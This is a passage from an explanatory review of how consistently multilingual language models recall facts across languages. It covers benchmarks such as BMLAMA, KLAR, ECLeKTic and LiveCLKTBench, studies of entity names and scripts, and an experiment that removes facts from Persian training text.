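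The example question in the paper is what the original language of *The Godfather* is. In English, the model ranks Italian first, English second and Russian third, so it gets the question wrong. The table shows the results for three different rankings in Spanish. The paper calculates the result for the middle one.

| Ranking in Spanish | $O_1$, $O_2$, $O_3$ | Consistency | Right in Spanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
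| Italian, English, Russian | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | no |
| Italian, Russian, English | 1, ½, 1 | 0.88 | no |
| English, Italian, Russian | 0, 1, 1 | 0.33 | yes |

Here the model ranks the answers identically in both languages, so it is perfectly consistent but wrong in both. If it then learned the right answer in Spanish only, its top two Spanish answers would swap places and its consistency would fall to 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, although the model had improved.

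With ten possible answers, two unrelated rankings have an average RankC score of 16%, so that is the level of chance. A question can score at most 37% if the first choices differ. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza consider two languages highly consistent from about 63%, which is the weight RankC gives to the first choice. Two languages can reach that score without always giving the same answer. If their first choices always matched, they would score at least 79%, because a shared first choice also counts towards the top two, the top three and so on.

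### Results from 2023

The table gives averages for six of the models that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza tested on the 17-language version. Consistency is the average RankC over all pairs of languages. Guessing would give a P@1 of about 10%.

| Model | Consistency | P@1, all languages | P@1, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 23.1% | 21.1% | 42.2% |
| BLOOM-3b | 25.2% | 26.0% | 54.7% |
| BLOOM-7.1b | 26.3% | 27.8% | 56.4% |
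| LLaMA-7b | 28.5% | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| XLM-R (large) | 32.0% | 32.5% | 46.8% |
| mT5 (large) | 32.3% | 33.4% | 47.4% |

BLOOM-3b's consistency of 25% is not far above chance. A question scores at least 79% when the model's first choice is the same in both languages, so on average at most about 32% of first choices can have matched between two languages. BLOOM-3b has over five times as many parameters as BLOOM-560m but is only two points more consistent. The researchers warned that consistency might remain a problem in much larger models.

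The size result hasn't held up. Han and colleagues measured how often a model's first choice was the same in two languages, using their translated BMLAMA. Agreement rose from 40.6% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 61.0% for the 27-billion version, and GPT-4o reached 66.2%. Accuracy also rose between the two Gemma models, from 41.7% to 61.7%. The 2023 table shows the same link, with consistency and P@1 within two points of each other for every model. RankC doesn't use the answer key, but a model that gives the right answer in two languages also gives the same answer in both.

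Some pairs of languages were far more consistent than others. Consistency was high in all the models between Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related and both use Cyrillic. It was also high when Vietnamese and Turkish were paired with western European languages, which are unrelated to them but also use the Latin alphabet. In the 53-language version, the correlation between RankC and how closely two languages are related was 0.28 to 0.40, depending on the model, while its correlation with the share of tokens they had in common was 0.69 to 0.74. The token correlation was still above 0.6 when the researchers counted tokens in a separate set of translated sentences.

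They conclude that facts spread between languages mainly through shared pieces of words (tokens). For example, asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two languages shared most of their tokens overall, but these two prompts shared few. The correlation might also reflect names that are spelled alike, and later studies such as *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) examine names directly.

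A small experiment suggests that spelling isn't the whole explanation. The researchers altered BLOOM-3b's weights so that, in English, it would complete "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft" instead of "Apple". They then compared the scores of the two names in four other languages, where the names were written with the same tokens as in English. Microsoft's share was 88% in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, whose RankC with English was about 50%, but only 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek, whose RankC was about 25%. In five other edits, the false answer also won in Spanish and Vietnamese and lost in Hungarian and Greek. The evidence is thin, since it comes from six edits to one model.

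### When consistency misleads

Newer models are still far from consistent by this measure. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports RankC scores of 39% to 42% on BMLAMA for five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. These scores cover only language pairs that include English, which tend to be more consistent, so they aren't comparable with the 25% from 2023. Training each model to rank the answers alike in both languages raised RankC by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy in languages other than English rose by a similar amount, although the training didn't indicate which answers were correct.

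Consistency can also rise while a model gets worse. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BMLAMA to fit an adjustment to Aya Expanse's internal activations, meant to bring other languages closer to English. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the adjusted model's RankC rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the 25% expected from guessing. The model chose the same letter nearly every time, in every language.

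Resck and colleagues guard against this with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often the answers match, and $P_e$ is how often they would match by chance, given how often the model uses each option. If a model picks A for 90% of the questions and B for the rest in both languages, but chooses independently in each, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 82% and κ is 0. RankC does not correct for chance.

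Researchers also disagree about whether to rank the wrong answers. Han and colleagues argue that only the first choice matters for a question like "What is the capital of China?" and that the rest of the ranking can distort the result. Liu and colleagues keep RankC because it allows comparison with earlier work, and because rankings don't depend on how words in a language are split into tokens or how high the model's probabilities are in that language. In practice the two measures differ less than this disagreement suggests, because RankC gives most of its weight to the first choice.

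### SWORD

BMLAMA tests whether a model can pick the right answer from a list. In *SWORD* (September 2026), Park, Kang and colleagues tested whether models reject false statements equally well in eight languages. They started with a copy of Wikidata containing 788 million triples and kept only those whose subject, relation and object had labels in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. This left 2.1 million, or about 0.3%, though some triples may have been dropped because they don't make a sentence on their own.

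From these they drew 500 facts and made four false versions of each. Two replace the subject or the object with a random entity, and two use a more plausible entity that occurs with the same relation. If an altered triple was in Wikidata, the program drew another. Wikidata is incomplete (only 38% of the people whose entries Kronk counted have a citizenship listed), so a few of the "false" statements may be true. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned every triple into a sentence in each language, producing 20,000 statements. Five models then judged each one as true, false or unsure.

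The table compares German with Korean, leaving out the "unsure" answers. The second column averages over the four kinds of false statement. The last column is the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false ones accepted, calculated before rounding. A model that gave the same answer to everything would score zero there.

| Model (German / Korean) | True accepted, % | False rejected, % | Difference, points |
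|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 / 88 | 53 / 30 | 38 / 18 |
| Mistral Nemo | 74 / 76 | 73 / 56 | 47 / 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 / 67 | 84 / 84 | 56 / 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 / 40 | 87 / 90 | 38 / 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53 / 27 | 88 / 95 | 41 / 22 |

Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher in Korean than in German on true statements alone, but it also accepted 70% of the false statements in Korean, so it was mostly answering "true". Its Korean score was 26 to 28 points below its German one on the plausible false statements, compared with only about five points below on MMMLU.

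Park and colleagues find this weakness in Llama and Mistral but not in Gemini or Qwen3. They caution that Qwen3 rejects false statements well in Korean and Japanese partly because it tends to answer "false". The last column supports this, since Qwen3-14B scores 19 points lower in Korean than in German, a drop almost as large as Llama's. Gemini has the smallest gap, but it generated the sentences, which may have helped it.

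Surprisingly, models rejected the plausible false statements at least as often as the random ones in 59 of 80 comparisons. The researchers suggest that the models rely on how familiar a combination of names is and respond erratically when it is very unfamiliar.

Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, which may explain part of its result. Mistral Nemo had a similar problem even though its developers claim support for both. The researchers themselves could check the sentences only in English and Korean and, less thoroughly, in French and Japanese.

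All eight languages have large amounts of text, and adding even one more greatly reduced the number of facts. When the researchers tried Arabic, they had to drop every fact for which any of the five statements lacked an Arabic label. The published percentages fit 184 remaining facts, which would mean that adding Arabic removed nearly two thirds of the original 500.

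## Whether a model lacks the fact or only the entity's name

Suppose a model has learned from English text that a certain Belgian footballer was born in Ghent. To answer a Telugu question about his birthplace, it has to connect the Telugu spelling of his name with the English text, then write "Ghent" in Telugu script. If it fails with either name, the benchmark marks it wrong, just as it would a model that never learned where he was born. Scores on mLAMA, X-FACTR and BMLAMA can't distinguish these cases. Newer studies try to distinguish them by testing names on their own or by changing only the name in a question.

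### KLAR

Several of these studies use KLAR, which Wang and colleagues made from the 17-language version of BMLAMA. They grouped BMLAMA's sentences by template and used GPT-3.5 to match each template to a Wikidata relation, which gave 42 relations. They dropped relations with fewer than 30 facts and those that allow several right answers, such as shared borders. This left 20 relations and 2,619 facts, about 39% of BMLAMA's questions. More than a fifth of the facts concern capitals.

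GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions for each relation, all ending in "The answer is:", and translated them into the other 16 languages. The researchers reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and checked the rest by translating them back. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) later found translation errors and wrong answers in KLAR, but doesn't report how many.

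KLAR takes its facts from BMLAMA, so most of its entities are probably well known. Models are likely to have more trouble with entity names in the facts that BMLAMA had to leave out.

### Answers lost in the last layers

Wang and colleagues had seen Llama 2 form the right answer in English in its middle layers and then output a wrong one in Chinese. To find out how many such answers they could recover, they replaced the model's last layers with a linear function, fitted for each language on 25 facts per relation that the model already got right. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for Llama 2 in 12 languages, and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM-560m in seven. The function contains little factual information, so most of the extra right answers must have been available in the middle layers.

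Translating the question into English and the model's answer back did much worse, at 53.9% for Llama 2 and 28.0% for BLOOM. Wang and colleagues blame the translation software. Strict marking may also have worsened the results, because a name that has been translated twice must still match the spelling in the answer key.

### Testing the names by themselves

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tests separately whether models can answer factual questions and whether they can translate the names involved. In the first test, 12 models from four families answer the KLAR questions in all 17 languages. In the second, they translate each fact's subject and object from one language to another. Every prompt in both tests begins with three solved examples. For example, a Japanese-to-English translation prompt lists the Japanese names for France, Serbia and Italy with their English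 equivalents, then gives the Japanese name for the United Kingdom. A translation counts as correct if the output contains the full name in the answer key.

For each of the 136 language pairs, the researchers compared the translation scores with the consistency of the model's answers. They measured consistency with the Jaccard index instead of RankC. This index is the number of facts the model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one, so a model that gets 60 facts right in both languages and 40 more in only one scores 0.6.

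Consistency rose with the translation scores in every model, with correlations above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. This fits the idea that names cause the failures, but the same correlation would appear if models simply handled some languages better than others. A model trained on plenty of Spanish and Catalan text will do well on both tests for that pair, and many names are spelled the same in the two languages.

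The researchers then looked at single facts, counting a fact as aligned for a pair of languages if the model could translate at least one of the fact's two names in at least one direction. The table gives the share of aligned facts for seven of the models, followed by their accuracy on the KLAR questions as written and with the subject's English name in the prompt.

| Model | Right in both languages | At least one name translated | Accuracy, as written | English name instead | English name added |
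|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 35% | 94% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | over 99% | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 94% | 53% | 60% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 99% | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 98% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 12% | 59% | 27% | 28% | 31% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24% | 88% | 43% | 54% | 56% |

When a model could translate neither entity's name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. The researchers conclude that consistency depends on matching names. But such cases are very rare for the larger multilingual models. Gemma 3 12B failed to get a fact right in both languages about 127,000 times, and it had translated neither name in only about 1,000 of those cases. A complete failure to translate names therefore accounts for at most 1% of its misses, compared with up to 46% for OLMo 2 1B. The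 1% surely understates the trouble with names, because a model that can write "Paris" in Japanese isn't counted as failing even if it can't read the Japanese name of the country.

### Putting the English name in the prompt

The last three columns of the table are better evidence, because only the name changes. In one version the researchers replaced the Japanese word for France with "France", and in another they added "France" in brackets after it. In all 12 models, adding the name worked better than replacing it.

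Adding the entity's English name removed about a ninth of Gemma 3 12B's wrong answers and nearly a quarter of OLMo 2 13B's. OLMo's developers trained it mainly on English text, so it has probably learned many of these facts only in English, and the English name helps it retrieve them. Larger models gained less from the added name in all three multilingual families, but they gained more in OLMo, whose smallest model may not have learned enough facts to benefit. Across the models, the gains were largest for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

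Adding the English name could also help a model guess. KLAR includes questions about people's native languages, and BERT could sometimes guess these from the spelling of a name. Putting "Ceccaldi" in brackets after the Japanese spelling may give a model the same clue. But the English name doesn't help a model that has found the answer and can't write it in Japanese, so the gains don't reflect that part of the problem.

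A foreign name in the prompt doesn't seem to affect a model's recall by itself. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* puts KLAR facts into short English scenes, such as a business traveller filling in government forms in some country. Giving the traveller an Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese name in Latin letters changed accuracy by about a point at most. The fact being tested is about the country, so the model doesn't need the traveller's name to recall it.

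### A foreign name in an English sentence

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, kept mLAMA's English sentences but replaced the subject with its name in each of the other 52 languages. For example, "Paris is the capital of" began with "Paris" in Arabic or Tamil letters. They compared the model's five most likely answers with those for the all-English sentence, using a form of RankC without a list of candidate answers. For comparison, they also ran the sentence with no subject.

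For XLM-R and Llama 3, script mattered more than language family or geography. mT5 and a related model were less sensitive to all three. When the researchers followed the answers layer by layer, agreement for Arabic and Tamil names was close to agreement with no subject, so the models seem to have got little information from the names.

The comparison makes results look better than they are for languages that use the Latin alphabet. Many names, such as "Philip Brown", are the same in English and Danish, so swapping one language's version for the other's can't change the answer. The measure also counts agreement with the English answer, even when that answer is wrong.

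Larger models weren't much more consistent across languages. Training on mixed-language sentences, or training a model to match words across languages, helped most, especially for languages in other scripts. Ordinary instruction training did little. Ai and colleagues also compared XLM-R with a version whose vocabulary is over three times as large, which leaves fewer word pieces for languages to share. The version with the larger vocabulary was slightly more consistent, so they conclude that a shared script helps a model but isn't essential.

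### Script or language

Two languages with different scripts usually differ in many other ways. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, used a regression to separate these differences. They tested five models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-OSS-120B and two versions of Qwen3. The questions came from MultiLoKo and from ECLeKTic, which draws on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language.

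The regression estimates the chance of a right answer from the model, the question's source language, and the model's score on a reading test in the prompt language. It also includes whether the prompt and source share a script, a language family, or a language. A shared script added 12.1 percentage points to the estimated chance on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Sharing a family or a language made no significant difference after accounting for script. By this estimate, a model that reads Spanish and Indonesian equally well is about as likely to answer a question from a Spanish article correctly in Indonesian as in Spanish.

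Some of those 12 or 13 points may come from the questions. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so the translated questions could be ambiguous or wrong. In a second experiment, they kept the questions unchanged and started the models' reasoning with a phrase containing the key name in its original language. A control used the same phrase without the name. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic in per cent, with the control first.

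| Model | Prompt and source in different scripts | Same script |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 → 20.7 | 24.8 → 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 → 28.6 | 32.7 → 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 → 24.7 | 30.1 → 31.2 |

The name helped more when the scripts differed, but it reduced the average gap between the two columns by only about a quarter, from 6.5 points to 5.0.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, found a much larger effect on the same benchmark. They kept the name in its original language and translated only the rest of the question. This recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost when questions were asked outside their source language. The studies used different models and measured the gap differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A Hindi name in a Hebrew question may also be a clue that the answer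 is in Hindi text.

### Unsteady answers

Piratla and colleagues doubt that models fail to recognise the names altogether. One of their questions, taken from a Hindi article, is when Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year, 1992, in Hindi, but is often wrong in Hebrew. If the model didn't recognise the name at all, its Hebrew answers should be random years, but they are scattered around 1992.

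The researchers drew ten answers to each question in each language, converted them to vectors that represent their meaning, and compared each language's average. On about 90% of ECLeKTic's questions, the averages were as close as two correct answers would be. They conclude that knowledge is rarely missing and that models are mostly less certain in the second language. But if the correct answer is 1992, the average can be close to it even when all ten answers are wrong, so a model with only a rough idea of the entity might produce the same pattern.

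Piratla and colleagues also gave models each question together with translations into up to five other languages, none in the source language's script. With five translations, the share of cases in which a model answered correctly in both the source and prompt languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. They attribute this to more consistent answers. But each translation also spells the entity's name differently, so better name recognition could explain the gain equally well.

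### Whether reasoning or training helps

The gap between scripts persists in models that reason before they answer, and the models in Bandarkar and colleagues' study reasoned almost entirely in English. The researchers tried to change the content of the reasoning, not its length, by training two models on examples that consider what a name might originally have been. In one example, a Hungarian question asks when "Dzeelda" came out, and the reasoning concludes that this probably means the game series *The Legend of Zelda*. Gemini wrote the examples, and the researchers accepted wrong answers because they wanted to teach the habit rather than the facts.

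The smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9% after training on 387 examples, or about 37 more correct answers out of some 4,600. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on prompts in non-Latin scripts and by 0.7 points on those in Latin script. Bandarkar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have learned facts they fail to retrieve, but the gains are too small to be conclusive.

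Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, looked for the cause in the first stage of training. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed texts about them into the training data of new models. Each fact appeared up to about 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then estimated how much one mention in the second language adds to accuracy in the first, as a percentage of what a mention in the first language adds. In a 360-million-parameter model, this was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 5.9%.

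Next they trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to their tokens. Grammar, spelling and vocabulary were identical, yet the figure was −2.6%, so essentially nothing carried over. When the researchers made each token share half of its internal representation with its counterpart in the other copy, the figure rose to 82.7%. A lack of shared tokens is therefore enough to stop facts from carrying over, and a name in Arabic script shares few tokens with its English form. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary, and spelling out the others in Latin letters, raised the English–Arabic figure to at most 12.6%, so tokens can't be the only obstacle. These models are far smaller than current commercial systems.

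### Missing names in the knowledge base and in the model

A question that uses a rare spelling from Wikidata tests whether a model knows the name as well as the fact. If the label is wrong, the question may be about something else. Von Rad and colleagues faced this problem in PolyFact, which has about 59,000 facts in 12 languages and uses names supplied by a language model where Wikidata had none. They later checked every answer's name against Wikidata and Wikipedia article titles, and had Claude Opus 5 review 7,708 unconfirmed names that seemed to be translations by meaning. It judged 275 of them (3.6%) wrong. The error rate was highest in Swahili (6.9%), where the usual mistake was translating a proper name as if it were an ordinary word.

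A strong model can also reject correct names. In a later check, Claude flagged 302 cases in which a name seemed to refer to the wrong entity, but 117 of the disputed names were official Wikidata labels or aliases. Some of those could be errors in Wikidata, but others are probably correct names that Claude didn't recognise.

Gaps in Wikidata can carry over to a model through training. Von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on PolyFact and tested it on KLAR. About 55% of KLAR's facts belong to relations whose answers are proper names. But these relations accounted for 76% of the French answers and 73% of the Spanish answers that went from right to wrong after training. The researchers attribute these losses to Wikidata labels that are actually English names, which taught the model to answer in English. In Russian the share was 61%, barely above chance.

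The names missing from Wikidata are probably the ones models find hardest, but this has not been confirmed. Wikidata has fewer names for entities that few people look up, and *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* cites evidence that models recall less about entities that are rare in their training data. If these are largely the same entities, a benchmark that requires a name in every language excludes the questions where names would cause the most trouble.

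Piratla and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that models fail because they lack an entity's name in the language of the question. They counted how many of six languages with different scripts had each ECLeKTic entity's name on the web, and found little relation to the number of languages in which a model answered correctly. One question asks which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, in India. The name appears online only in Hindi, English and Korean, but the model answered correctly in almost every language. A model can sometimes work out an unfamiliar spelling from its sound, in which case the lack of a written name in a language is weak evidence that the model won't recognise the entity. But nearly all of ECLeKTic's entities are obscure, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of how well known entities are.

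To test the link directly, researchers would have to check, entity by entity, whether the names missing from Wikidata are also the ones a model fails to translate. Von Rad and colleagues have published data close to what this test needs. For each question, they count the languages in which Wikidata or Wikipedia confirms the answer's name. Comparing scores on confirmed and unconfirmed names would show how much an unconfirmed name lowers accuracy, provided the two groups of facts are equally hard in English.

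## How researchers test whether a fact could be learned in a language

Suppose names cause no trouble, and a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly in English and 40% in Persian. It may have learned the facts separately from English and Persian text, with the Persian text covering fewer of them. Or it may have learned all the facts it knows from English text and can use two thirds of them in Persian. Either would produce these scores. Equal scores wouldn't show that facts carry over between languages either, because a model with enough text in both could reach 60% in each by learning the facts separately.

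To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which facts a model could have learned in which language. Companies rarely publish their training data, and it is usually too large to search fact by fact. Researchers therefore either look for facts that probably appeared in only one language or control the training text themselves.

### ECLeKTic

The voice actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in the German versions of his films. Meister had an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the other large editions. A model that names him when asked in Korean who dubs Pitt in German has probably transferred the fact from German.

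Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, built a benchmark from topics like this. They took the July 2023 Wikipedias in 12 languages and drew 100 random articles from each, accepting only articles with at least 100 views that year and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Gemini wrote a question and answer in the article's own language, called the source language, from its first ten sentences. Native speakers discarded general-knowledge questions and added context that a foreign reader would need, so that "Ambev" became "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". The researchers then had the questions machine-translated into the other 11 languages, and a second group of people corrected the translations, working through English. Of 1,200 possible questions, 384 survived, from 16 in German to 64 in Hindi. (Some later studies use 383.)

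The benchmark has two scores. Let $N$ be the number of pairs of a question and a language, $N_s$ the pairs whose question the model answers correctly in the source language, and $N_b$ the pairs it answers correctly in both languages:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{N_b}{N}, \qquad \text{transfer} = \frac{N_b}{N_s}$$

Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives accuracy in the source language, which is the second column below. All figures are percentages.

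| Model | Right in source language | Transfer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 77.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 60.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 40.3 | 8.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18 | 38.9 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 23.5 | 2.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9 | 17.2 | 1.6 |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro scores come from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), a blog post named after the benchmark. The published scores seem to include each question's source-language version, where every correct answer counts as "transferred". If so, a model that transferred no knowledge between languages would still get a transfer score of about 8%.

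Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese questions asked in Japanese to 100% for German questions asked in Indonesian. The 100% is based on at most 16 questions, but transfer was generally easier between languages that share a script, as German and Indonesian do. Facts from Hindi articles also transferred to other languages more often (78.6%) than facts from articles in other languages transferred to Hindi (59.6%).

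Only specific hints helped Gemini 2.0 Flash much. Telling it to draw on other languages raised its overall score from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the article's title in that language raised it to 47.4%. Some of that last gain may come from fixing a name the model couldn't recognise. When the researchers added the article's opening text to the prompt in the source language, the score was 94.3%. The model could evidently read Hindi and answer in Korean, so its main difficulty was retrieving the fact.

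### What the transfer score measures

In the Qwen 2.5 family, the overall score kept rising with model size, but the transfer score levelled off at about 14 billion parameters. A model five times larger gained only about seven points. Goldman and colleagues conclude that larger models mainly retrieve more facts in the source language.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, argue that even the transfer score depends on how reliably a model answers in the source language. If a model answers a question correctly in half of its attempts in every language, it does equally well in all of them, but its expected transfer score on that question is only 50%. To correct for this, they asked 20 models each question ten times in each language. They then fitted a line through the origin that predicts the share of correct answers in other languages from the share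 in the source language. A slope of 1 means that the model does as well in the other languages as in the source language.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a transfer score of 61%, compared with 53.5% for the 20-billion-parameter version. Both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model answered more questions correctly in every language, but it was no better at carrying facts from one language to another.

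The slope still doesn't show where a model learned a fact. For that, ECLeKTic relies on Wikipedia. Goldman and colleagues assume that a model was trained on the article's content several times in the source language, and that people write little about the topic in languages without an article. The second assumption is weaker, because news sites and fan pages cover many topics that Wikipedia doesn't, and a fact can appear in an article about something else. Many Indians write about local subjects in English, which could explain part of the high transfer from Hindi.

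The researchers also built a second set of 964 questions from each Wikipedia's most viewed articles, and asked each question only in languages without an article on its topic. The models ranked in the same order, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%. This shows that the results don't depend on obscure topics, but the second set can't test the assumption about Wikipedia because it relies on the same assumption. Newer models could also have learned the answers directly, because editors may have written some of the missing articles since 2023, and the questions and answers have been online in all 12 languages since 2025.

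### New facts in LiveCLKTBench

*LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using facts newer than the model. The researchers collected films, music videos and sports matches from January to August 2025, at least six months after each model's training data ends. They asked the model for a short summary of each item and dropped any item it described correctly. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 400 four-choice questions on the remaining 80 items, for example about the final score of a baseball game. It also translated the questions and source documents into English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers then trained a model further on the documents in one language and tested it in the others.

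This method rules out earlier exposure almost completely. If a model trained on the English documents answers correctly in Japanese, it can't have learned the result from Japanese text. But it may have guessed, and the scores don't correct for guessing. Four of the models are also in the ECLeKTic table, and their transfer scores differ greatly between the two tests.

| Model | ECLeKTic | LiveCLKTBench |
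|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 74.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9% | 64.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17.2% | 56.7% |

LiveCLKTBench has only five languages, all with plenty of text, and the models had just studied the documents. Its questions are also multiple choice, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. Dividing the scores as before shows that the models' accuracy was only about 40% to 55% even in the language they had just trained in, so many of their right answers must have been guesses. One question asks for the recurring theme in the lyrics of Alex Warren's "Ordinary", with "love and longing" as one of the options. A model that guesses this correctly in French will probably do so in Japanese too, and the benchmark will count that as transfer. All six models tested had their lowest transfer scores on sports, where results are hard to guess.

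Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Chinese than among the European languages, and often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English.

### Removing facts from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, published in September 2026, Oji, Braun and colleagues at Linköping University took facts out of the training text instead of adding them. They started with a small model of 572 million parameters, trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They then trained it further on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English so that it wouldn't forget its earlier training. They repeated this with several altered versions of the Persian text.

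The test has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations. In 386 of them, the general facts, the subjects are known worldwide, such as Albert Einstein. The other 114 are Persian-related, with subjects from Iran or the Persian-speaking world. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed candidates, and a native speaker checked them against Wikidata and Wikipedia. The researchers avoided subjects so common that removing them would have distorted the text. Removing Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft would have cut about 6% of it.

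A native speaker also wrote five Persian templates for each relation, placing the answer wherever it sounds natural. Like Wiland and colleagues, the researchers score complete sentences. They use one right and four wrong answers for each fact and average the scores over the five templates. Random wrong answers are answers to other questions about the same relation. Hard ones are close to the truth, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace, so that a Persian-sounding name doesn't give the answer away.

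The researchers made four altered versions of the Persian text. In the first, they removed every sentence that names both the subject and the object of a fact. In the second, they removed every sentence that names the subject. In the third, they replaced the sentences about a subject with neutral ones that only mention its name. The fourth was a control, in which they removed a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that names a subject or object from the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the hard wrong answers, where guessing would score 20%.

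| Persian training text | Share removed | Persian accuracy | On facts right in English | On facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English only) | – | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 0 | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Without subject–object sentences | 0.6 | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| Without subject sentences | 8.5 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Subject sentences replaced | 8.1 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
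| Random sentences removed | 7.8 | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Removing every sentence about the subjects cut Persian accuracy by 14 points, while removing a similar amount of other text had no effect, so the model had learned many of these facts from Persian text. The model trained without those sentences still scored 6.4 points higher (32 more facts out of 500) than the model that had never trained on Persian. Some knowledge did carry over from English, but it accounts for less than a third of the gain from the complete Persian text.

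Removing only the sentences that name both subject and object wasn't enough. Accuracy stayed at 40%, and the model still got right 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English, which it couldn't have carried over from English. The researchers suspect that it pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences.

Keeping the subjects' names in neutral sentences lowered the score further. The model may have learned a separate Persian concept of each subject, with no facts attached and no connection to its English knowledge. But when the researchers phrased the prompts as questions, the version with the names did slightly better than the one without them, so the experiment doesn't settle whether seeing a name helps.

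After the subjects were removed from the Persian text, the model got right in Persian 41.5% of the general facts and 25.0% of the Persian-related facts that it had got right in English. The 25.0% is weak evidence because it represents six facts out of 24. The model got few Persian-related facts right even in English, where their subjects had a median of 284 mentions, compared with 196,000 for general subjects. Across all the facts, transfer rose with the number of English mentions, from close to the English-only model's score for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions to about 50% for those with more than 100,000.

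### Why changing the training text supports a causal claim

Famous facts appear often in both English and Persian text, so a model tends to get the same ones right in both languages even if it learns them separately. With the complete Persian text, accuracy in Persian was 27.6 points higher on the facts that the model got right in English than on the others. Someone testing only that model could mistake the whole difference for transfer. Without the subjects in the Persian text, the difference fell to 15.5 points, so nearly half of it depended on that text.

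Oji and colleagues write the effect they want to measure as

$$E[Y \mid do(X_{en}{=}1, X_{fa}{=}0, M{=}0)] - E[Y \mid do(X_{en}{=}0, X_{fa}{=}0, M{=}0)]$$

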